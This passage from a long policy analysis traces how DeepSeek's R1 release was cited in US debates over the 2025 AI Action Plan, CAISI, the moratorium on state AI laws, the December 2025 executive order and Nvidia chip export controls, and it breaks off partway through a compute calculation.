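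Anthropic (2025) drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. It had tested R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even from a user with obviously malicious intent. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to directly threaten national security, but it worried that a later model might be, and that anyone could download that model before the government knew what it could do. It therefore asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and expand the government's ability to test American and foreign models quickly. If tests produced evidence of critical risks, Anthropic thought the law should require developers to test for them.

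Anthropic asked for neither preemption nor relief from copyright law. It asked for tighter chip controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors at little direct cost to Anthropic, since it sells no chips. A testing requirement would also have cost Anthropic less than companies that did not already run such tests, as Anthropic did. Platformer thought Anthropic was describing safety concerns as national security matters to get them past the administration.

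| Company | Lesson drawn from DeepSeek | State AI laws | Copyright | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US lead is narrow | Override rules on frontier model security for companies that join a federal program | Protect training as fair use | Voluntary |
| Google | None | Override laws on frontier models | Keep existing exceptions | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | The government must be able to test new models quickly | No request | No request | Build capacity now, possibly require tests later |

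Meta cited DeepSeek to defend releasing the weights of its Llama models. In its submission, quoted by Platformer, Meta warned that restricting exports of American open models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which the world builds. It also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data was fair use.

These submissions support Platformer's observation that OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek to support policies they had already been lobbying for. OpenAI used R1 to argue for fewer rules, while Anthropic used it to argue for more testing. Google asked for much the same relief as OpenAI without using R1 in its argument.

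### How officials wrote the plan

The plan lists Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio (in his second job as national security adviser) as its authors. Dean Ball, a policy adviser at OSTP, did most of the drafting. He said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left the government, that controlling the draft gave him influence because he could decide between agencies that wanted different things.

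By late April, the draft was about 75 percent similar to the published version. Ball then spent two and a half months negotiating with agencies. He ran 20 to 40 small negotiations at once, sending each agency only the passages that concerned it, and used AI to predict the agencies' objections. White House offices saw the whole draft about a month before publication. The plan's provisions therefore had different origins, and DeepSeek could have influenced some but not others.

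Ball's account gives some clues about those origins. He had done most of his research before joining the White House that spring. He found a small share of the public comments extremely useful, especially those on electricity for data centers. *America's AI Action Plan*, his Hyperdimensional post on the day of the plan's release, called the public's input "essential", though officials can be expected to say this when thanking thousands of people. DeepSeek does not come up in the Statecraft interview, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't matter, because the interviewer didn't ask about it and most of the conversation was about how the government works.

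Kratsios gave firmer evidence on timing when he spoke at CSIS. He said Trump's team had debated during the transition whether to write another AI strategy to replace Biden's policy, and had decided it wanted a list of actions instead. The transition ended on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek was not the reason for writing the plan, though it could have shaped the contents.

### Where the plan mentions China

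The main title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is *Winning the Race*. The plan says on its first page that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it just as "we won the space race". Axios (2025) reported on the day of release that the plan focused on beating China and gave industry permission to move as fast as it liked.

The AI Action Plan never mentions DeepSeek, even in its introduction or 30 footnotes. China comes up in only three places in the text. One is an instruction to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Another is a remark that China has rapidly expanded its electricity grid while American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. The third is a section on Chinese influence in international bodies, which accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and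 surveillance. Elsewhere the plan refers to "adversaries" and "rivals", which most readers would take to mean chiefly China.

The AI Action Plan also describes the United States as the global leader in models, chip performance and data center construction. Later it says that "America currently leads on AI capabilities" and concludes that dangers found in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, officials who found a danger in a new American model would have about that long to prepare for a Chinese one. The plan expresses more concern about electricity, and about scientific data, where it says adversaries have "raced ahead".

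The AI Action Plan never estimates the size of the American lead or claims that it is shrinking, and its case for deregulation does not depend on how large the lead is. In OpenAI's submission, by contrast, the narrowness of the lead was the main reason to act.

### Open-weight models

DeepSeek probably had its clearest influence on the section about open models. The AI Action Plan gives ordinary reasons to support them: start-ups can adapt them freely, companies with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and academics need access to the weights for research. It then adds that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

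This geostrategic reason closely resembles Meta's warning in March that DeepSeek could set the world's standard and spread authoritarian values. Semafor reported that American start-ups' use of DeepSeek's model had disturbed US officials. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, whose author was campaigning for an "American DeepSeek", likewise treated the passage as expressing the motive for that campaign. He had helped write a research institute's comment to OSTP and had spoken privately with White House staff.

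DeepSeek also weakened the main security argument against open models. Before R1, people worried about China had a reason to oppose releasing American weights, since Chinese researchers had reportedly used Llama to build military applications. Once a Chinese company had released a comparable or better model, keeping American weights secret would deny China much less. It would also leave other countries to build on Chinese models, so rivalry with China could now be a reason to support openness.

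The administration would probably have supported open models anyway. Interconnects noted that a Commerce Department agency had already published a favorable report on them under Biden. Andreessen and other investors close to Trump wanted them, as did many people who commented on the plan. By July, most start-ups building on open models were using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Interconnects. DeepSeek was the most famous example of a wider trend, and officials might have reached the same view from Qwen alone, though probably more slowly.

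The plan's practical measures are modest. The government would help create a market, like those for commodities, where start-ups and academics could buy computing power without signing long contracts. It would also expand a program that gives researchers access to computers, data and models, and encourage smaller businesses to use open models. None of these measures would fund the training of a model to rival DeepSeek's, and the plan lets each developer decide whether to release weights. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* doubted that this was enough. It argued that the government would have to give at least $100 million to nonprofit developers or compel the leading companies to release open models, unless those companies came to see a business reason to do so.

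### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute's future was uncertain in early 2025, and in March Platformer described it as "currently being gutted". All three companies wanted a body like it to exist. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute, Google wanted the Commerce Department to lead voluntary testing, and OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact between companies and the government.

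On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation. But CAISI kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also directed it to evaluate adversaries' AI systems and to check them for hidden back doors.

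The Action Plan repeated and extended this task seven weeks later. CAISI was to compare the abilities of American and foreign models, track adoption of the foreign ones, and look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence". It was also to study Chinese models for censorship and, where appropriate, publish the results. Under a separate item, it was to work with intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.

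OpenAI had asked for very similar tests in March, when Lehane proposed comparing American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries" and checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The similarity suggests that officials borrowed from OpenAI but doesn't prove it, because people who work on national security use these phrases all the time. Anthropic had also proposed testing foreign models and gave R1 as its example.

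Several facts suggest that DeepSeek was a major reason for this provision. Few Americans used Chinese language models before January 2025, so the government had little reason to test them for American users until DeepSeek's chatbot became popular. The plan's censorship test addresses the complaint that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies made about the chatbot in January. CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September, covered only DeepSeek's. The US government's older worries about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, might eventually have led to similar tests, but probably not this soon.

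The Action Plan called for studying Chinese models rather than banning them, which Interconnects took as a sign that an immediate ban on DeepSeek or Qwen was unlikely. The plan's closest provision to the limits OpenAI proposed is an instruction to keep adversaries' hardware and software out of the infrastructure that supports American AI.

### Safety measures in the plan

Parts of the AI Action Plan would expand the government's work on the dangers of AI. The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It calls for a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model from doing harm), and adversarial robustness (making a model resist inputs designed to mislead it). The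 plan's stated reason is that military commanders can't safely rely on systems whose behavior they can't predict.

The plan also called for CAISI to work with developers to test their frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. This left testing voluntary. The plan did not adopt Anthropic's proposal that the law might one day require it.

The biosecurity section is stricter. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order synthetic DNA from a company. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen both the ordered sequences and the customers. It calls for the government to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Such checks are useful whichever AI model an attacker consults, including a downloaded Chinese one.

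Anthropic's test of R1 may have helped the case for this section, since it showed a freely available model answering questions about biological weapons. But Biden's order had already called for screening DNA orders, and interest in AI's role in biological attacks long predated R1. Ball had also been thinking about such measures before R1. His interviewer at Statecraft recalled that he published a proposal in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released the model, for how Trump's administration could take AI safety seriously.

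Anthropic welcomed the safety testing and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. Several do match, including one for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign AI more closely. Anthropic still wanted strict chip controls and transparency standards for developers. Ball had expected some critics to call the plan too cautious about risk and others to call it not cautious enough, and was surprised by how well people received it.

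The plan places no new testing duties on companies that build AI, but it treats some dangers as serious enough to warrant government research and testing and, for DNA orders, binding requirements. It therefore doesn't fit the simplest account, in which fear of DeepSeek led Washington to abandon safety.

### Exports and electricity

On July 23 Trump also signed three executive orders, which are listed on the government's *AI Action Plan* website. One promotes exports of the "American AI Technology Stack", meaning chips, data centers, models and applications sold together. Another speeds up permits for data centers, and the third is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

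Kratsios traced the export order to his experience with Huawei during Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade other governments to remove the company's equipment from their telephone networks. Many refused, even where he thought Western technology was better, because China offered a complete package with financing and the United States did not. The new order directs American development banks to help finance such packages for AI. DeepSeek, whose free models were attractive to countries with little money, may have made the matter seem more urgent, but by Kratsios's account the idea was already years old.

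DeepSeek is an even less likely source of the energy measures, since R1's apparent efficiency, taken alone, was a reason to build fewer power plants. Trump had wanted more electricity for AI since his campaign, and the companies all asked for it too. Anthropic wanted another 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, and Google called electricity the main near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. The comments on data center power probably influenced this part of the plan more than DeepSeek did, since Ball had found them so useful.

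### Federal rules and the FTC

The plan would almost certainly have called for repealing federal rules even without DeepSeek. It directs OSTP to ask businesses which regulations hinder AI, and the White House budget office to work with agencies on revising or repealing them. It bases this work on a government-wide deregulation order that Trump signed on January 31. Trump had already promised in 2023 to revoke Biden's AI order.

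The AI Action Plan's explanation for the revocation doesn't involve China. It quotes Vice President Vance's Paris speech against heavy regulation, then says this "is why" Trump rescinded Biden's "dangerous actions on day one". Vance gave that speech three weeks after the revocation, so it can express the reasoning but didn't cause the decision.

The plan also orders a review of cases at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Officials were to review every investigation begun under Biden to make sure that it did not unduly burden AI innovation, and to review the commission's past orders and settlements and seek to change or cancel any that did. Nothing in the wording or timing connects the review with China. Lighter enforcement could help American companies compete with DeepSeek, but so could relaxing any rule that costs them money.

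The measures against "woke" AI are equally domestic in origin. The plan calls for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from its voluntary guidelines on AI risk. The Republican platform made a similar complaint in 2024. The same section of the plan also calls for testing Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. DeepSeek probably prompted that measure, but it had nothing to do with the other two. Interconnects raised the concern that evaluations of Chinese values could get mixed up with the American argument about woke AI.

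The plan does not mention copyright. OpenAI had used DeepSeek most dramatically on this subject, warning that America would lose the race without fair use. The omission doesn't mean that the White House disagreed with OpenAI, since it may have preferred to leave the question to the courts. But invoking China was not enough to get a request into the plan.

### Federal money and state AI laws

OpenAI and Google both got part of what they wanted on state AI laws. The Senate had voted three weeks earlier to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A White House plan could not override state laws by itself, but it could influence how agencies spent money. The AI Action Plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". It directed agencies with discretionary AI programs to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and to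 limit funding if the state's rules might make the funding less effective.

The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. If they did, the commission might be able to challenge some of them under the Communications Act of 1934.

DeepSeek's influence here is hard to separate from that of the companies. Lehane had used DeepSeek to argue that state laws helped China, and this may have persuaded some officials. But Google made the same request on the ground that different rules in different states slow companies down, and the AI Action Plan doesn't repeat Lehane's argument about China. It says only that American companies must be free of red tape to "maintain global leadership", and that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

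The AI Action Plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. This qualification probably reflects a disagreement among Trump's supporters. On an episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast recorded on his last day at the White House, Ball described a political right divided between people who wanted technology left alone and people who deeply distrusted the big technology companies (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said his job had been to find a path they could all accept. The plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so a state that wanted to keep its federal money had to guess which of its laws the agencies would object to.

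## The campaign to block state AI laws

Under the AI Action Plan, the administration could only threaten to withhold money from states whose AI laws it disliked. Earlier in 2025, Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Supporters said the country needed this moratorium to beat China, and in April one of them presented the idea to Congress at a hearing about DeepSeek.

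### Two lessons from one release

A subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on April 8. Its chairman, California Republican Jay Obernolte, said that America must not "stifle our innovators with burdensome regulations" while China raced ahead with fewer constraints, according to Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used "China Has Caught Up" as the first heading in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025). Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about a surprise from China. DeepSeek's R1 was such a surprise, and Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus followed it with new systems within two months. Thierer argued that export controls would not contain China and that copying its industrial policy would not beat it, so America had to run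 faster. The fifth of his eight recommendations was a national framework that "preempts or puts a moratorium on" almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals.

Obernolte asked why those proposals were a threat. Thierer answered that a small company facing so many rules and definitions would struggle to compete with "things like DeepSeek". He counted 958 bills that morning, most of them in the states, and acknowledged that not all had passed.

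R1 was evidence of what a Chinese company could build, but not of how much state laws burdened American companies. Thierer's answer included no example of a model that a state law had delayed. He had already proposed a moratorium in an R Street essay in May 2024, eight months before R1, when he thought America was comfortably ahead. He still supported one when he thought China had caught up.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, disagreed about the facts. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he called the Sputnik analogy "technically misleading" and put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models, an estimate based on V3, which was further behind than R1. He drew three lessons. Chinese open-weight models could contain hidden back doors, which would become more dangerous as companies gave AI agents more work. The government needed its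 own experts, because its first reaction to DeepSeek had relied on the company's own account of its models. And DeepSeek's dependence on American chips gave Washington leverage through export controls. He made no recommendation about state laws.

Fist did raise one doubt about regulation that follows more directly from DeepSeek's release. Testing a model before release can't keep a dangerous ability from spreading for long if developers elsewhere soon publish open models that also have it. He proposed that American companies use their lead to prepare. A company that found its new model was good at hacking would warn the government and the operators of power grids and similar systems, then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. His doubt supports taking measures beyond testing, but doesn't justify stopping states from requiring tests.

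Of the other two witnesses, Gregory Allen of CSIS wanted the government to enforce its chip controls better, and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University wanted more public research and a strong data protection law. Several Democrats said the administration was damaging America's position by firing scientists.

Obernolte agreed with Thierer that Congress should override state laws, but only after it passed its own rules for AI. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he said. Without those rules, he argued, Congress would lack the "moral authority" to set limits on the states.

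### Altman before the Senate

On May 8, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that America "has to beat China" and could choose either its own tradition of free enterprise or Europe's "command and control policies". He complained that Biden's executive order had inspired similar efforts in state legislatures. He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet, and cited a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes from 1998. The 1998 law actually set a three-year moratorium, which Congress later extended, and it covered only certain taxes.

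Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming most directly connected competition with China to state laws. She said that the American lead was "shrinking to about only six months" and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a patchwork of state rules would affect the country's ability to compete. "I think it would be quite bad," he replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules and wanted a single, light federal framework, as OpenAI had requested in March.

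Altman used a stronger word, "disastrous", when Cruz asked a different question, about a European system in which the government approves AI products in advance. Cruz had compared that system with California's SB 1047, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature had passed it before the governor vetoed it. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, replied that nobody on his side was proposing advance approval. When Schatz asked whether companies could simply regulate themselves, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good".

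Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also opposed advance approval, including by states, but he gave a reason for Congress to write its own rules. The United States has never passed a national privacy law, so most large American companies follow Europe's, even at home. A country that wants to influence the world's rules for AI "must do something", he said. By this reasoning, blocking state laws without passing a federal one could weaken America's influence over those rules.

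*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential to the witnesses. Cruz said afterward that losing the race to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

### The House bill

House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill that carried most of President Trump's domestic program. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The text, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, barred state and local governments from enforcing their rules on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. States could still have passed such laws, but they would have had no effect until the ten years ended. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500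 million to modernize federal computer systems, according to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*.

Before the vote, the bill's managers limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws with criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this would let states keep prosecuting people over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The bill also exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

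Even so, the ban covered much more than the frontier models that compete with DeepSeek. It included "automated decision systems," which could mean the scoring software that employers and landlords use. PolitiFact found that most enacted state AI laws dealt with health care, crime, employment, elections, the courts and the government's own use of AI. Wisconsin, for example, required political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content. Suspending that law would probably not help an American laboratory stay ahead of a Chinese one. A moratorium meant to help American laboratories compete with China could have covered only rules on developing frontier models.

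The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had tried to remove the moratorium, but the Rules Committee rejected her attempt. Obernolte voted for the bill although it contained no federal rules to replace the state laws it would block.

The vote is weak evidence that the China argument persuaded the House. IAPP noted that the bill's effects on taxes and spending got far more attention. On June 3, Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote on X that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill. The China argument clearly appealed to some of the Republicans in charge of technology policy. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the committee that wrote the provision, had said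 in April that China's rise in advanced computing "really is an existential threat", a remark that Thierer quoted in his testimony.

Support for a moratorium extended beyond Republicans. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), prepared for another House hearing in May, Thierer pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had endorsed the idea. Polis had himself signed, with reservations, one of the broadest state AI laws.

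### The Senate rewrites it, then removes it

Senate rules restrict reconciliation bills to budget matters, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His June 5 text kept the ban at ten years but applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. Critics, including Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered states' existing shares of a $42 billion program for bringing broadband to rural and poorly served areas.

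Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the opposition within Cruz's party. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the period to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies grounds to challenge almost any of these laws.

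Blackburn dropped the deal in less than a day. She said the new text could still allow large technology companies to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", MeriTalk reported. She, Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey then proposed removing the moratorium altogether, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

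Cruz relied heavily on arguments about China in the last days of the campaign. In an interview republished by The Daily BS (2025), he said that if America lost the AI race, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position". The White House's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the moratorium, and Sacks had said in June that the race was very close. The moratorium was also the top priority of large companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

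Early on July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and Cruz voted against his own proposal. In his floor speech, Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the compromise's failure and said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to IAPP. The Associated Press reported that he listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and left-wing groups. He left out the many Republican officials who had opposed it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

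### How opponents answered the China argument

Those Republican officials included 17 governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who asked congressional leaders in late June to drop the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written against it in May. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that the moratorium would prevent states from protecting children from harmful chatbots.

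Most opponents did not dispute that America was in a race, but argued that people needed protection now and that Congress had failed to provide it. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn said on the Senate floor. She listed bills on privacy and deepfakes that Congress had not passed, and said the states had acted instead. After the vote, Cantwell said that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

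Two critics addressed the competition argument more directly. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told PolitiFact the claim that state laws impede innovation relied on "a caricature of state regulation as being burdensome and chaotic". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, writing in The New York Times on June 5, sympathized with the worry about China but called a ten-year ban far too blunt. He thought AI was changing too quickly for the country to go that long with neither state nor federal rules. He proposed a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks.

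Amodei's objection is harder for supporters of the moratorium to answer because it holds even if they are right that a patchwork of state laws helps China. Congress could solve that problem by passing one national standard, but the House bill would have blocked state laws without setting one.

The China argument was therefore enough for the House leadership and the White House, but not for the Senate. Senators did not necessarily reject the race framing, though. Cantwell had said at the May hearing that she was "all for winning" and wanted the country to move fast. Axios (2025) reported that the Republicans who objected thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants.

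The margin also makes the opposition look larger than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters such as Cruz had nothing to gain by voting for a provision that was sure to lose. An earlier vote on the five-year version might have been much closer.

### The attempt to revive it

Cruz tried again in September with a framework for AI legislation that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). With it he released a narrower bill, the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies try out new uses of AI where outdated federal regulations stood in the way, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. The bill did not itself block state laws.

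At a hearing that day, Cruz asked Kratsios why laws such as those in California and Colorado threatened American AI. Kratsios replied that "a patchwork of state regulations is anti-innovation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Elsewhere, Cruz made the fuller argument about China, saying that if China won, AI would become "a tool for global surveillance and control", according to the committee's *We Must Do Both*. This explains why losing would be bad, but it doesn't explain how a state law would cause the United States to lose.

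In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea on November 18, writing on Truth Social that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The negotiators never published a final text, so the proposal had no settled terms to compare with the earlier versions.

Much of the same opposition returned. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the plan, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". On December 2, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill was not the best place for the plan.

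### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose part of their money from the broadband program Cruz had tried to use in June. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

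The order directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws at odds with the administration's policy. The draft was not to override state laws on certain subjects, including child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. At the signing, Sacks said the administration would not push back against child-safety laws.

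The order says that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It names neither China nor DeepSeek, but Trump brought up China when he signed it. According to the Associated Press, he told reporters that there would be "only one winner" and that Chinese companies had one place to go for government approval, while American companies might have to deal with 50 states.

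Sacks had argued differently in January, writing that China would obviously not hamper its own AI companies with rules like Biden's. Trump now said that China did regulate its companies, but through one government. On that view, America's disadvantage is having many regulators, and a single federal law could remove it, even a strict one. The administration also wanted the federal rules to be "minimally burdensome", which the comparison with China did not support.

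An executive order can't cancel a state law. It can direct federal lawyers to sue, and it can influence grants over which agencies have some discretion, but a court or Congress has to block the law itself. Before Trump signed his order, DeSantis said that only Congress could override the states.

### State laws and preemption in late 2026

California and New York passed laws on frontier models during the campaign. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It uses the same compute threshold as Biden's order, so it would not cover a model trained with as little compute as V3. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act about a week after Trump's executive order. Under the House version of the moratorium, neither state could have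 enforced its law before July 2035.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By October 2026, a dispute over Colorado's law had reached the courts. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats it as the test case.

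In Congress, Obernolte tried to meet the condition he had set at the DeepSeek hearing. In June 2026, he and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that combined preemption with federal measures on AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the bill would also write existing AI programs into law. Its preemption was narrower than the 2025 moratorium because it would last three years instead of ten and cover only state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

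Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals then before Congress to regulate frontier AI, including one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws. After Democratic gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

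## Chip export controls and bans on DeepSeek's products

Supporters of the state-law moratorium argued that beating China required fewer rules for American AI companies. Other politicians, many of them also Republicans, cited the same race to argue for tighter limits on the chips Nvidia could sell to China and for keeping DeepSeek's products off government computers. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that every day that loopholes stayed open, the Chinese Communist Party gained ground "in its race to outpace and outmaneuver us", South Asian Herald reported.

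### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The Biden administration first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. It wanted to deny China the most advanced chips and any substitutes while letting American companies keep selling weaker ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Loopholes*. The rule blocked only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

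Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that met the interconnect limit, and that Chinese buyers would have to make do with a 2017 model until then. They didn't realize that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let the company disable a faulty part instead of discarding the whole chip. By blowing fuses on the A100, then the best chip on the market, Nvidia slowed the interconnect to below the limit while keeping the full processing power, and it sold the altered chip in China as the A800. The H800, a similarly slowed version of the newer H100, required some redesign, but this didn't take years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives this account, based partly on interviews with government and industry sources.

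Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood its mistake by December 2022. It did not block the A800 and H800 until October 2023, after the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion over roughly the year when the A800 or H800 was legal, though some of that was for other kinds of chip. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle during this period because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones.

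DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. It would have a motive to lie if it had used H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. But V3's design supports this claim. Many of its engineering tricks reduce the data passed between chips, which helps most when the interconnect is slow, as it is on the H800. The analyst Ben Thompson made this point, and CSIS considered it strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, though this doesn't rule out its having used other chips too.

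SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated the whole stock of chips held by DeepSeek and its parent fund:

| Nvidia chip | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | Until April 2025, and again from that summer | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 |

The estimated total is 60,000 chips, or 50,000 without the older A100s, so both numbers appear in accounts of DeepSeek. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by the middle of 2022, before the controls began. If the estimate is right, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, were necessarily banned from export to China when Nvidia sold them. DeepSeek might have used even those legally by renting them in a foreign data center, because the controls covered shipping chips to China and not using them remotely.

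### What R1 showed about the controls

In a January 2025 CSIS essay, Yasir Atalan treated R1 as proof that export controls "cannot kill innovation". Atalan wanted more targeted restrictions instead of blanket ones, and better enforcement against the black market. But Atalan also predicted that a chip shortage would stop Chinese companies from offering AI services worldwide, because answering users' questions also takes a lot of compute.

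In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), R1 is evidence of gaps in the early rules and not that controls can't work. If the administration had blocked the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 update. RAND put the H20's processing power at 6.7 times less than the H100's, which the H800 matched. On that basis, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would have become

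2.788 million × 6.7 ≈ 18.7 million chip-hours

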